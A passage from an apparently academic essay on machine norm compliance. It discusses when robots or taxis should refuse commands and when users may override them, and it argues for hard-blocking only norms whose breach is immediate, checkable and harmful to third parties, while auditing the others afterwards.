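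The centre could instead try to regiment everything, but Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that a machine that always does as it is told may be unsafe. For example, a robot guide dog should refuse its owner's command to cross on green if a car is running the red light. They also argue that people should be able to override some refusals. A passenger who urgently needs a hospital may override a taxi's refusal to make an illegal U-turn, provided they understand the violation and accept liability for it. The passenger may not override a refusal that protects bystanders, who have not agreed to the risk.

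Slavkovik and colleagues discuss requests from users, which they distinguish from norms, but the taxi example also shows a drawback of regimenting norms. If the taxi were physically unable to make the turn, neither it nor the passenger could respond to the emergency. Regimentation would also prevent open protests against bad norms, such as the enforcer's refusal to fine sellers on remote islands. If software collected every fine automatically, those sellers would keep paying until someone happened to ask why so many of them were late.

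This is a reason to regiment only some norms. Ghoroghi blocks any command that the verifier predicts might break the temperature ceiling, because the harm would be immediate and would fall on people who cannot renegotiate, and because a program can check for it in seconds. The building's carbon limit meets none of these conditions well, since one afternoon's emissions are small and hard to forecast. The agents can therefore exceed it, and an audit based on meter readings determines what they owe.
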